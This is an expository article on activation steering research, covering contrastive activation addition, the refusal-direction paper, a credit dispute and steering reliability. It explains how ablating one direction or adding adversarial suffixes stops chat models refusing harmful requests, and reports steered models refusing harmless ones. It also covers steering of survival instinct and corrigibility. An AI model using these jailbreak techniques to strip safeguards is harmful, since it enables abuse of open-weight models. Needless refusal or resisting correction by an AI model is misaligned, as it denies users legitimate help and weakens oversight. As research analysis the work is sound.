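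The forum post also compares CAA with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of the desired behaviour. Readers noticed that examples of non-sycophantic answers seemed to make the 13B model more sycophantic. One called the comparison quite unfair, since a model can't easily tell from a few ordinary answers that the examples are about sycophancy. A member of the team agreed that nobody had optimised the prompts, and added that every experiment had used a system prompt asking for honesty. The published paper instead compares CAA with system prompts, which the team had found to be stronger than few-shot examples. Later researchers have compared steering against better prompts and other forms of training.

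### Steering compared with fine-tuning

To compare steering with training, the team fine-tuned the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions, rewarding either the answers that matched a behaviour or the opposite answers. GPT-4 then rated the model's free-form replies. In the table, "towards" means training to show the behaviour and "away" means training to avoid it.

| Behaviour | Original model | Vector added | Trained towards | Trained towards, vector added | Vector subtracted | Trained away | Trained away, vector subtracted |
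|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 | 2.60 | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 | 4.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
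| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 4.34 | 4.36 |

For corrigibility, hallucination and myopia, steering a fine-tuned model shifted its behavior more than fine-tuning alone in both directions. For the other four behaviors, it did not do so in both directions, although training the model away from survival instinct had already reduced it to zero. Adding the refusal vector to a model trained to refuse made it refuse less.

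On its own, fine-tuning was usually the stronger method. It raised five of the seven behaviours more than the vector did, and lowered four of the seven more. Some gaps were large, with training towards accepting shutdown giving 8.86, compared with 5.66 for the vector. The team hadn't tuned the training settings, and says better ones would probably shrink what steering adds. On the other hand, the table only covers multipliers of −1 and +1. CAA also takes less compute, at about five minutes on one GPU for each vector, while fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two.

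The sycophancy result is weaker evidence for steering over fine-tuning than it looks. Fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic reduced its free-form sycophancy rating to zero, which Rimsky and colleagues explain as a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to conversation. But the model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. It had apparently never learned the behaviour, so its free-form score is little evidence about whether fine-tuning generalises.

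The forum post describes an earlier version of this experiment in which training did work. The team fine-tuned only layer 15, and the model then got more than 95% of the held-out multiple-choice questions right. The judge model (Claude 2) rated 8% of the original model's free-form replies as sycophantic, compared with 12.5% after fine-tuning, 22% with the vector and 32.5% with both. Here steering increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did, and the combined increase was larger than the sum of the two separate ones.

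Most developers want less sycophancy, though, and the experiment couldn't show which method reduces it most. The sycophancy rate was 1% after subtracting the vector, 2% after training against sycophancy, and 2% after doing both. One reader argued that fine-tuning had essentially solved the problem and steering had added nothing. Turner replied that both methods had already brought the rate close to zero, leaving no room for further improvement, and offered to run a harder test.

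Turner also argues that the two methods should differ because once fine-tuning has made the model almost certain to choose A, it learns nothing more from that question. CAA runs the model on both answers and compares the activations, so it can still pick up differences in what the model would output next. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, which is that CAA weights every answer equally, while in ordinary fine-tuning the model learns less from answers it already considers likely. If so, reweighting the training examples might capture much of the benefit, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

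### Effects on general knowledge

To look for side effects, the team used MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They took ten questions from each subject and kept the correct answer and one wrong one. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the seven vectors added or subtracted, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and the team concluded that CAA does not significantly affect performance.

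Random guessing between two options would score 0.50, so the drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the unsteered model's 0.13 margin over chance. The largest drops came from subtracting the hallucination vector (0.57) and the sycophancy vector (0.58), two of the changes a developer would most want to make. The scores are average probabilities rather than counts of correct answers, so the model may have become less confident without getting many more questions wrong.

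Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 0.02 on the 13B model and 0.01 on the 7B model. The team considered the effect too small to draw firm conclusions from.

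## The refusal paper: one direction in thirteen chat models

CAA's refusal vector had almost no effect on Llama 2's free-form replies. A few months later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they could switch refusal on and off in 13 chat models. Like CAA, they used a difference in means, but they computed it from different inputs. To stop refusals, they removed the direction instead of subtracting a fixed amount of it.

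### From a circuit to a single feature

The project began as a search for the refusal circuit, the set of parts in a model that together produce refusals. In December 2023, Andy Arditi posted the first results, on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, under the title *Refusal mechanisms*. He and Oscar Obeso did this work in SPAR, before MATS.

Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request and a harmless one, copied an activation from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request. They used 16 requests of each kind, all worded like "Tell me how to make a pie", with only the object changed. They used a quick measure of refusal, comparing how strongly the model favoured "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of its reply.

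Some of the results were predictable. For example, copying an early activation at the word "pie" just replaces the pie with the dangerous object. A more surprising result came from copying the activation at a bracket in the standard markup that follows the user's request. When the team did this in the early to middle layers, the model refused to explain how to make a pie and warned that pies can be dangerous without proper training. Because the response was still about pies, the team concluded that the model represents the task separately from whether the task is harmful, and that the patch had changed only the latter.

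They traced most of this signal to six attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer's attention step. When they copied only those six, the model half-refused, offering to help with the pie but not with any illegal ingredients. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused clearly.

A reader asked whether the reverse worked. Arditi replied that the team had tried switching the heads off on harmful requests, and replacing their outputs with those from harmless requests, but the model still refused strongly. The six heads were therefore sufficient but not necessary for refusal.

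The post also contained an early version of the later result. For each of the six heads, the team subtracted the average output on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The six differences were similar, and the team averaged them into a single "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it made the model comply with a harmful request, which switching off the heads had failed to do. The post gives only one example of this.

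At MATS, the team continued the circuit search with more methods. They write in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that they found a rough outline of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it. They then looked for a feature instead of components. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests trigger one intermediate feature, and that the model writes in a refusing mode once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and inserting it should cause them.

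They also suggest that the circuit search had stalled because there may have been no separate refusal circuit to find. Models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, and other research had indicated that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits rather than building new ones.

Arditi discovered that removing one direction was enough to stop refusals, and Aaquib Syed ran the first tests of which such interventions had an effect. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later recalled that this had been a "fallback idea". He hadn't expected much interest in it because he already assumed that most concepts correspond to single directions.

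### Extracting the direction

For each model, the team used 128 harmful requests from existing test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They recorded the residual stream just after each request, at the fixed tokens that the chat format places between the user's message and the model's reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but hasn't written anything. The direction is

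*r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests*

The two prompts in a CAA pair are identical apart from one letter, but the harmful and harmless requests here are not paired. A harmful request for a phishing email and a harmless one for a list of books differ in subject, wording and length. As in CAA, averaging preserves whatever the positive examples all share. The positive examples here are all harmful, and the model refuses nearly all of them, so the vector could represent either the harm or the refusal.

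The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and token position the team looked at. They used another 32 requests of each kind to choose the vector that best stopped refusals when removed, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They ran the main tests on separate requests, which avoided the overlap between layer selection and testing in the CAA paper.

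In the forum post, the team also uses PCA on the activations to argue that refusal is one-dimensional. The first component alone separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and from a certain layer onwards it matched the difference in means. They call this strong evidence, but I don't think it is. If two groups of points are far enough apart, the direction in which the points vary most will always be close to the line between the groups' averages. The result shows that harmful and harmless requests are far apart in the model's activations, which would be true even if refusal depended on several directions.

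### Adding and ablating, with numbers

Suppose again that the residual stream has two entries. The average activation is (9, 5) on harmful requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones, so *r* is (8, 6). Dividing *r* by its length, 10, gives the direction with length one, *r̂* = (0.8, 0.6).

To make the model refuse a harmless request, the team adds *r* at every token in the layer *r* came from. This moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

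To stop the model from refusing, they use directional ablation. It measures how far an activation *x* extends along the direction and subtracts exactly that much:

*ablated activation = x − (r̂ · x) r̂*

For a harmful request with activation (7, 4), the amount along the direction, *r̂ · x*, is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6.4, 4.8) leaves (0.6, −0.8), for which the amount along the direction is zero.

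| Request | Edit | Activation | Amount along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | (7, 4) | 8 |
| Harmful | direction ablated | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |
| Harmful | *r* subtracted | (−1, −2) | −2 |
| Harmless | none | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Harmless | *r* added | (8, 7) | 10.6 |
| Harmless | direction ablated | (−0.48, 0.64) | 0 |
| Harmless | *r* subtracted | (−8, −5) | −9.4 |

In this example, ablation hardly moves the harmless request, because there was little to remove. Subtracting *r*, as CAA would, pushes the same request far past zero, to a value the model may never produce by itself. Arditi similarly says in a comment that some features, such as refusal, seem to be either on or off, and he thinks it makes more sense to turn those off by ablation than by steering in the negative direction.

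However, the example is favourable because the harmless requests start close to zero. If a model's harmless requests were all at 20 and its harmful ones at 30, setting them all to zero would change both a great deal.

The team ablates the direction at every layer and every token so that no later layer can restore it. Ablating it everywhere may be unnecessary. In reply to a reader, Arditi reported that in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, ablating it at four neighbouring layers worked roughly as well. Editing the model's weights can also make the ablation permanent.

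### Thirteen models, two tests

The 13 models come from five families: Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B parameters), Yi (6B and 34B), Gemma (2B and 7B), Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). Their developers didn't all use the same kind of safety training, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's method.

To test whether ablation stops refusals, the team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. They gave each reply a refusal score, based on whether it contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

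Neither score would be enough alone. Nonsense from a damaged model contains no stock phrases, so the phrase check would count the model as no longer refusing, but the classifier should rate the nonsense as safe. The classifier can't distinguish a refusal from an evasive answer. If both scores fall, the model has most likely stopped refusing and started to provide harmful content.

The models refused nearly all the requests without the edit. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model, and that the models produced unsafe replies instead. The requests were all direct and plainly harmful, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases, such as a question about medication doses that could come from a nurse or from someone at risk.

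The paper also tested the reverse by adding the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca requests. The models then refused many of them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification can be addictive and should not be used there.

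The team considered this half of the result unsurprising. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had added a "harmfulness" direction to another chat model, Vicuna 13B, and raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. They hadn't reported stopping refusals, though, and Rimsky's team had tried to and failed in free-form replies. (Whether this makes the paper new is a matter of dispute, which the next section takes up.)

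It isn't clear why ablation worked where CAA had failed. Arditi's team took the direction from real requests instead of answer letters, and they removed it at every layer instead of subtracting a fixed amount at one. Either change could explain the difference. Ablating CAA's own refusal vector would help separate the two explanations, but neither team ran that experiment.

### Effects on other abilities

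To check whether the edit stopped refusals by damaging the models, the team gave them standard tests after editing: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many percentage points the largest model in each family gained or lost.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
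| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes are small and go in both directions, as expected from noise. The main exception is Yi 34B's 1.4-point loss on MMLU, which is unlikely to be chance because MMLU has about 14,000 questions.

TruthfulQA is different because all five models got worse on it. The team points out that the benchmark's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also note that other researchers saw the same drop after removing refusals by fine-tuning. The loss therefore doesn't seem specific to ablation. It suggests that whatever makes a model refuse also helps it reject some false claims, and that removing refusal slightly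 weakens this ability.

These tests are a better check than CAA's cut-down MMLU, but they still consist mostly of short questions with known answers. A model could keep its scores and still become worse at long conversations, for example. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures of a chat model's coherence are flawed.

### Suffixes that stop refusals

Besides ablating the direction, the team studied adversarial suffixes, which can stop a model from refusing without any edit to the model. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often gibberish, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply.

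If the direction controls refusal, a successful suffix should weaken it. The team tested this on Qwen 1.8B by comparing harmful requests with no suffix, with a random suffix and with a successful one. The direction remained strongly present with the random suffix, but the successful suffix suppressed it to a level close to that of harmless requests.

They then looked at the attention heads that contribute most to the direction. With the working suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the harmful request to the suffix. In this case, at least, the suffix seems to prevent refusal by drawing the heads' attention away from the request.

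This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the team's own edits, but it comes from one suffix on the smallest of the 13 models. It also contrasts with an earlier finding by Zou's team that their harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B still identified harmful requests accurately when a suffix had stopped the model from refusing them. If both results are right, the direction in Qwen tracks refusal more closely than harm, since activation along it falls when refusals stop, even though the request is just as harmful. But the two teams tested different models and suffixes, which could also explain the difference.

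### The effect of the system prompt

The clearest exception to the main result appears in the team's comparison with other jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The team used HarmBench, a standard test in which another model judges whether each reply carries out the harmful request. The attack success rate is the share of replies judged to do so. HarmBench requires each model to run with its default system prompt, and the team also reported results without one.

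| Edited model | Success rate with default system prompt | Success rate without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt makes little difference for Qwen, and if anything the edited models carry out requests more often when it is included. For Llama 2, the prompt blocks most of the edit's effect. The edited 70B model carried out fewer than one in twenty requests with the prompt and more than six in ten without it. The high rates without the prompt also show that the edited Llama 2 models could still carry out the requests.

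Qwen's default prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant, whereas Llama 2's is a long paragraph that, among other things, forbids harmful or unethical content in answers. An edited model can still follow instructions, so it may decline a harmful request because of the prompt, even though its trained tendency to refuse is gone.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports a follow-up analysis showing that the content of the prompt alone doesn't account for the difference between the two families. Something about the models must matter too, and one possibility is that Llama 2's training made it follow system prompts more closely.

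There is also some independent evidence for a second route to refusal. According to the forum post, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that system prompts hardly change the separation between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The prompts move the activations in another direction, which more directly influences how likely the model is to refuse. If Llama 2's prompt does this, ablating the direction between harmful and harmless requests would leave much of the prompt's effect in place.

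This protects Llama 2 very little against someone who has the weights, because that person also chooses the system prompt and can leave it out. It matters much more for the scientific claim.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

The team claims that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it stops models from refusing harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. The six attention heads from the circuit search had passed the sufficiency test but failed the necessity test, so a direction that passes both is a real advance.

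Calling the direction "necessary" and "sufficient" for refusal claims more than the experiments can show. The Llama 2 results directly contradict necessity, because the models edited to remove the direction still mostly failed to comply when the default system prompt was present. For these models, the necessity claim holds only under the conditions of the main test.

Showing that a direction is necessary for refusal also doesn't show that it is the only one. Removing a second direction could stop refusals too, just as a car won't start without fuel or without a battery. To show that refusal depends on a single direction, somebody would have to search for others and fail to find them. Arditi's team didn't attempt this, but later researchers did, and they disagree with the paper about the geometry.

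The evidence for sufficiency has a different weakness. The team adds the full difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at every token, an intervention Arditi has called "pretty extreme". The result shows that a strong signal along the direction causes the later layers to produce a refusal, but a signal as strong as those in ordinary conversations might not be enough on its own.

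In the published version, the team only considered vectors that caused refusals on the validation requests, so it isn't surprising that the chosen vector also caused refusals on the test requests. The paper shows that each model has at least one direction that causes refusals when added and reduces them when removed. That is still a substantial finding, because nothing guaranteed that any of the candidates would pass.

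The earlier forum post has stronger evidence on this point. For that post, the team chose each direction only for its ability to stop refusals, without considering whether it could cause them. When they added the same direction to harmless requests, the models refused them. Selecting the directions this way did not guarantee the second effect, so the result supports the idea that both effects come from the same feature.

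It is still unclear what the direction represents. The team found that it already separates harmful requests from harmless ones in base models, which have had no chat or safety training, so refusal training can't have created that separation. The most natural reading is that models learn to recognise something like harm from ordinary text, and safety training then connects it to refusal. This fits the team's earlier suggestion that fine-tuning adjusts what is already in the model, but fits less well with the suffix experiment, where the direction tracked whether the model refused rather than whether the request was harmful.

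Arditi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their method for finding the direction as a set of heuristics that others could probably improve, and they don't claim that the result will hold for larger or proprietary models. They also hadn't answered the project's original question. They could identify which direction to remove, but couldn't explain how a model computes it from a request or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

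## Were the papers new?

None of the three papers was the first to steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. Turner's team acknowledged this about their own work in the original ActAdd post, claiming only to be the first to do it in a language model without optimisation to find the vector. The CAA and refusal papers made similarly narrow claims. Critics argued that even these modest steps were variations on existing work, and in April 2024 two critics said the main refusal result had already appeared in their own paper.

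### Steering before ActAdd

The basic operation was already familiar from image generation. In 2016, researchers found a direction in an image model that corresponded to smiling, and moved along it to make generated faces smile. For language models, Turner and colleagues name the Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 as an early precursor. It used a separate classifier to push the model's activations towards a chosen attribute as it generated text.

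They take the term "steering vector" from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. That team tested whether the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) would write any given sentence if they added the right vector. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it repeatedly, making the sentence more likely. The model reproduced sentences almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle of the network, but it mostly failed when they added it at the embedding stage, before the first layer.

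Subramani and colleagues then tried to reverse the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, and computed

*offset = average vector for the target sentiment − average vector for the original sentiment*

Adding twice this offset changed "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is unpleasant." The method performed about as well as some systems built for the task, although larger offsets often made the text repetitive.

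This is a difference in means, a year and a half before CAA. However, the team averaged optimised vectors, not activations the model produced while reading text. They also had to find a vector that reproduced a review before they could change it. They could rewrite a known sentence this way, but they didn't show that one vector would change how the model continued an arbitrary prompt.

ActAdd removed the optimisation, and a user could apply the same vector to different prompts.

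Some readers thought the team had oversold this. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commented on the May 2023 post to ask for a fuller comparison with earlier work, particularly task arithmetic. That method, from December 2022, subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and adds the difference to change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks at first misread the formatting and thought the post cited only two related works, when it cited 14. The team clarified the layout and expanded its discussion of task arithmetic.

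Another commenter agreed with Hendrycks's underlying point. He saw changing weights and changing activations as variations on one idea, and considered averaging conceptually close to a single step of gradient descent. He thought the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a use they cared about, and that calling activation additions "a new way of interacting" with language models could mislead readers.

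Turner replied that task arithmetic needs fine-tuning and ActAdd doesn't. A third reader estimated that ActAdd therefore needs orders of magnitude less data and computation. Hendrycks then asked whether it performed worse as a result. That was a fair question, and we can't answer it for task arithmetic from the benchmark tables in later versions of the paper. But ActAdd's claim to novelty doesn't depend on the answer, because a method can be new by being much easier to use, even if an older one works better.

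### Parallel work in 2023

Less than a month after the ActAdd post, a Harvard group released a similar method. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make Meta's LLaMA models answer truthfully more often. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, picked the heads whose probes were most accurate, and shifted those heads' outputs in the "truthful" direction as the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, this raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

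Turner and colleagues say that Li's group at Harvard developed its method independently. The Harvard paper cites Turner's work as an example of using hand-selected vectors to change style, but the citation doesn't show that the method came from there. Unlike ActAdd, the Harvard method needs labelled answers and trained probes.

Li and colleagues' paper matters even more for judging whether CAA was new. One direction they tested was the average activation on truthful answers minus the average on false ones. They therefore used CAA's central calculation on question-and-answer data six months before the CAA paper, although they applied it to selected attention heads instead of the residual stream.

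In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues studied a much wider range of concepts, including honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text. They typically found a direction by taking differences between pairs of inputs and applying PCA, then used it both to detect the concept in the activations and to change behaviour.

The CAA paper came after ActAdd and credits it, along with posts Rimsky wrote earlier in 2023 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on reducing sycophancy. The paper appeared two months after *Representation Engineering*, but some of the work leading up to it came before *Representation Engineering*.

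| First public | Work | Where the vector comes from | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Optimised steering vectors | Gradient descent, once per sentence | Reproducing sentences, reversing sentiment |
| May 2023 | ActAdd | One pair of prompts | Topic and sentiment |
| June 2023 | Inference-time intervention | Probes or a difference in means, on selected attention heads | Truthfulness |
| October 2023 | Representation engineering | Usually PCA on differences between inputs | Honesty, emotion, harmfulness and others |
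| December 2023 | CAA | Difference in means over hundreds of answer pairs | Seven behaviours |
| April 2024 | Refusal direction | Difference in means between harmful and harmless requests | Stopping and causing refusals |

Rimsky and colleagues describe CAA as similar to ActAdd. They say they added a dataset of contrast pairs, used the vector at every position after the prompt, covered a broader range of behaviours, and compared CAA with system prompts and fine-tuning. The matched pairs and the comparisons are the more original part, since averaging was already in use elsewhere. Earlier teams had mostly shown that steering worked, whereas the CAA team tested seven behaviours in the same way and compared the results with the methods a developer would otherwise use.

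### The dispute over the refusal post

When the refusal post went up in late April 2024, it had no related-work section and didn't mention *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks, that paper's last author, posted a comment from its first author, Andy Zou, who wrote that section 6.2 of the paper "shows exactly this". Zou also pointed to a demonstration notebook in the paper's code repository, in which adding a "harmlessness" direction made a chat model comply with a harmful request.

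In section 6.2, Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find directions in Vicuna 13B that separated the two with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed high even when jailbreaks made the model comply, so they concluded that mistaking harmful requests for harmless ones was not the reason it complied.

They then used the directions to strengthen refusal. Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful instructions that had an adversarial suffix attached. Adding the harmfulness direction raised this to 81%, and a version that adjusted to each activation raised it to 83%.

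Arditi replied that his team had read section 6.2 carefully before writing and concluded that their finding was different. The section is about making one model refuse more, whereas their main result was a way to stop refusals consistently while keeping the model coherent. He agreed that causing refusals with established steering techniques wasn't new. The team hadn't known about the notebook, which covered only one prompt on one model.

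Zou and Hendrycks answered that stopping refusals only requires reversing the sign of the direction, and that either experiment shows the effect of a single direction. They considered ablation a form of vector subtraction with a particular coefficient. They had tried it and hadn't found it worth the complication. They also wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though they acknowledged that norms for a blog post are weaker.

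The point about ablation is algebraically correct but leaves out a practical difference. Ablation computes a new coefficient for each activation, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push harmless requests far past zero, as in the two-dimensional example for the refusal paper.

Reversing the sign isn't sure to work either. CAA's refusal vector hardly changed free-form replies in either direction, and Arditi reported that subtracting his team's direction at particular layers didn't reliably stop refusals without making the model incoherent. He offered to compare the two approaches properly if Zou's team had a more thorough demonstration.

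Section 6.1 gives Zou and Hendrycks a stronger case than section 6.2, which the argument centred on. In section 6.1, Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat and gave it harmful instructions from a set of 500. The unedited model complied with none of them, and the steered model complied with all. Adding a sadness direction did not have this effect. So six months before the refusal post, they had published a way to stop refusals by steering, and had shown it on a model with thorough safety training.

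That result doesn't show that refusal itself has a direction, though. The vector represented a mood, and the sample reply is full of excitement, so the edit changed much more than refusal. The authors presented the result as evidence that emotion affects compliance, and their table covers only compliance, not the model's other abilities.

Nina Panickssery, the lead author of CAA under her earlier name, defended the post's novelty. She said her own earlier forum post was, as far as she knew, the first to change refusal in a safety-trained chat model by editing the residual stream, but that the edit damaged coherence too much to be useful. She listed what she thought the new work added to both her post and Zou's paper:

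- removing refusal completely with much less damage to the model
- studying projection (the operation behind ablation) thoroughly
- taking the direction from harmful and harmless instructions, and testing where in the prompt to read it
- removing the same direction at every layer
- testing many models
- turning the edit into a permanent change to the weights

She noted that she wasn't in the research group, but she had guided Arditi and Obeso's earlier refusal project and later became a co-author of the paper, so she wasn't a neutral referee. On the other hand, she was arguing that others had improved on her own result.

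Zou and Hendrycks called Panickssery's list inaccurate. They said they had also used harmful and harmless instructions, targeted several layers, tried projection and edited weights. They were right about the instructions. On the weights, Panickssery answered that their method trains the model towards new activations, whereas the refusal team calculates the weight change directly, without training. She could find no such direct edit in their paper.

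The weight edit is a weak basis for claiming a new idea. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* presents it as a novel jailbreak, but Arditi had said in a comment that he wasn't sure it was new, and called it "just a nice trick" for making the ablation permanent. Belrose and colleagues had also already erased concepts at every layer in 2023, for grammatical categories and for gender.

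The range of models is the best-supported item on Panickssery's list. Zou's team had studied many models across their paper but only one in section 6.2, and showing the same effect in 13 models is a different kind of evidence from showing it in one. The claim about limited damage had less support in April. When a reader asked for measurements, Arditi agreed that the post needed them, and the paper included benchmark scores in June.

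The dispute ended within days. The team added a related-work section that described section 6.2 and acknowledged that it overlapped with their work on causing refusals. They also removed the post's citation instructions to make clear that it was an informal write-up. Arditi apologised for the omission and said the team had always planned to cite Zou's work in the paper, but he still denied that the two results were the same. Neel Nanda, who had supervised the project, agreed publicly that the earlier work was highly relevant. Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation would settle the matter, and later added that leaving one out of a forum post wasn't a big deal.

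One reader, who knew all the post's authors but hadn't worked on it, thought they had handled credit badly at first and had fixed it when pushed. He also thought the accusation of duplication was wrong, because changing an experiment and extending it to larger models is original work. That seems fair. Zou and Hendrycks had good reason to demand a citation, but section 6.2 doesn't contain the paper's main result.

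### Who should get credit for what

Nanda later wrote that he often meets people who wrongly believe *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced steering vectors. When it came out, the term was two years old and ActAdd had been public for just over a year. The paper itself cites ActAdd, CAA and *Representation Engineering* as earlier work on steering and describes the difference in means as a known technique.

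Nanda had also considered it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. He thinks many readers hadn't seen the idea before, found the refusal result a compelling demonstration of it, and credited the paper with the broader finding, which the team had "accidentally claimed".

His view of what was standard may reflect the circles he worked in. Li and colleagues had found that a second direction, at right angles to the first, also separated true answers from false ones better than chance, and concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. Researchers who knew that result had reason to test whether each new concept, including refusal, had a single direction. Expecting concepts to be linear also isn't enough to predict whether removing one direction will disable a behaviour that developers deliberately trained into a model.

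Among the MATS papers, ActAdd has the strongest claim to a new method, a simpler way of finding steering vectors. MATS shares that credit with the independent researchers on the team. CAA turned the approach into a repeatable procedure and compared it with the alternatives. The refusal paper applied existing tools to a behaviour that developers care about, and Nanda himself attributes its influence to the team having found a compelling application.

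It is harder to say how much later the field would have reached these results without the fellowship. Li's group developed a similar steering method within weeks of ActAdd, which suggests someone would soon have published one anyway. The refusal result may have been less inevitable. By 2023, Zou's team had the data, a direction and a working demonstration on one prompt. They had also tried projection, but saw too little benefit to pursue it.

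## Does steering work reliably from one input to the next?

Rimsky and colleagues judged CAA by its average effect over 50 questions per behaviour. An average can rise even when the vector makes many individual answers worse, so anyone relying on a steered model needs to know how often that happens. Later researchers reran CAA and scored each question separately.

### How an average can hide failures

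Suppose a developer wants a model to accept correction more willingly and tests a steering vector on six multiple-choice questions. Each question's score is positive if the model prefers the corrigible answer and negative if it prefers the other.

| Question | Score without steering | Score with steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | +4 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | +3 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
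| 5 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The average score rises by 1, and the model picks the corrigible answer three times instead of twice. But a third of the scores fall, and on question 5 the vector turns a corrigible answer into an incorrigible one.

The studies of CAA's reliability use a score of this kind. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw number called a logit, and the score is

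*score = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer*

The CAA paper used probabilities instead of the score. The two always rise and fall together, but raising the score by 1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 and a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. Steering therefore looks weaker in probabilities on questions where the model was already almost certain.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) summarised how well a vector works by fitting a straight line to the average score at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They call the slope of this line steerability. A steerability of 2 means that raising the multiplier by 1 adds about 2 to the score, and a negative value means the vector does the opposite of what the user wants.

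The same calculation gives a slope for a single question. A dataset's slope is exactly the average of its questions' slopes, so it can hide failures on individual questions, as the average score can.

A slope can also hide the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it. In the CAA paper, adding the sycophancy vector made the 13B model less sycophantic, but the best-fit line through its three scores slopes slightly upwards.

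### How often steering backfires

Tan's team tested 40 datasets on two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most came from the Anthropic collection that the CAA team had used, and covered topics such as political and religious views, personality traits and attitudes to power. The team computed each vector from 40% of a dataset's questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. Unlike in the CAA paper, the questions used to choose the layer did not overlap with the test questions. There were also usually about 500 test questions per behaviour, instead of 50.

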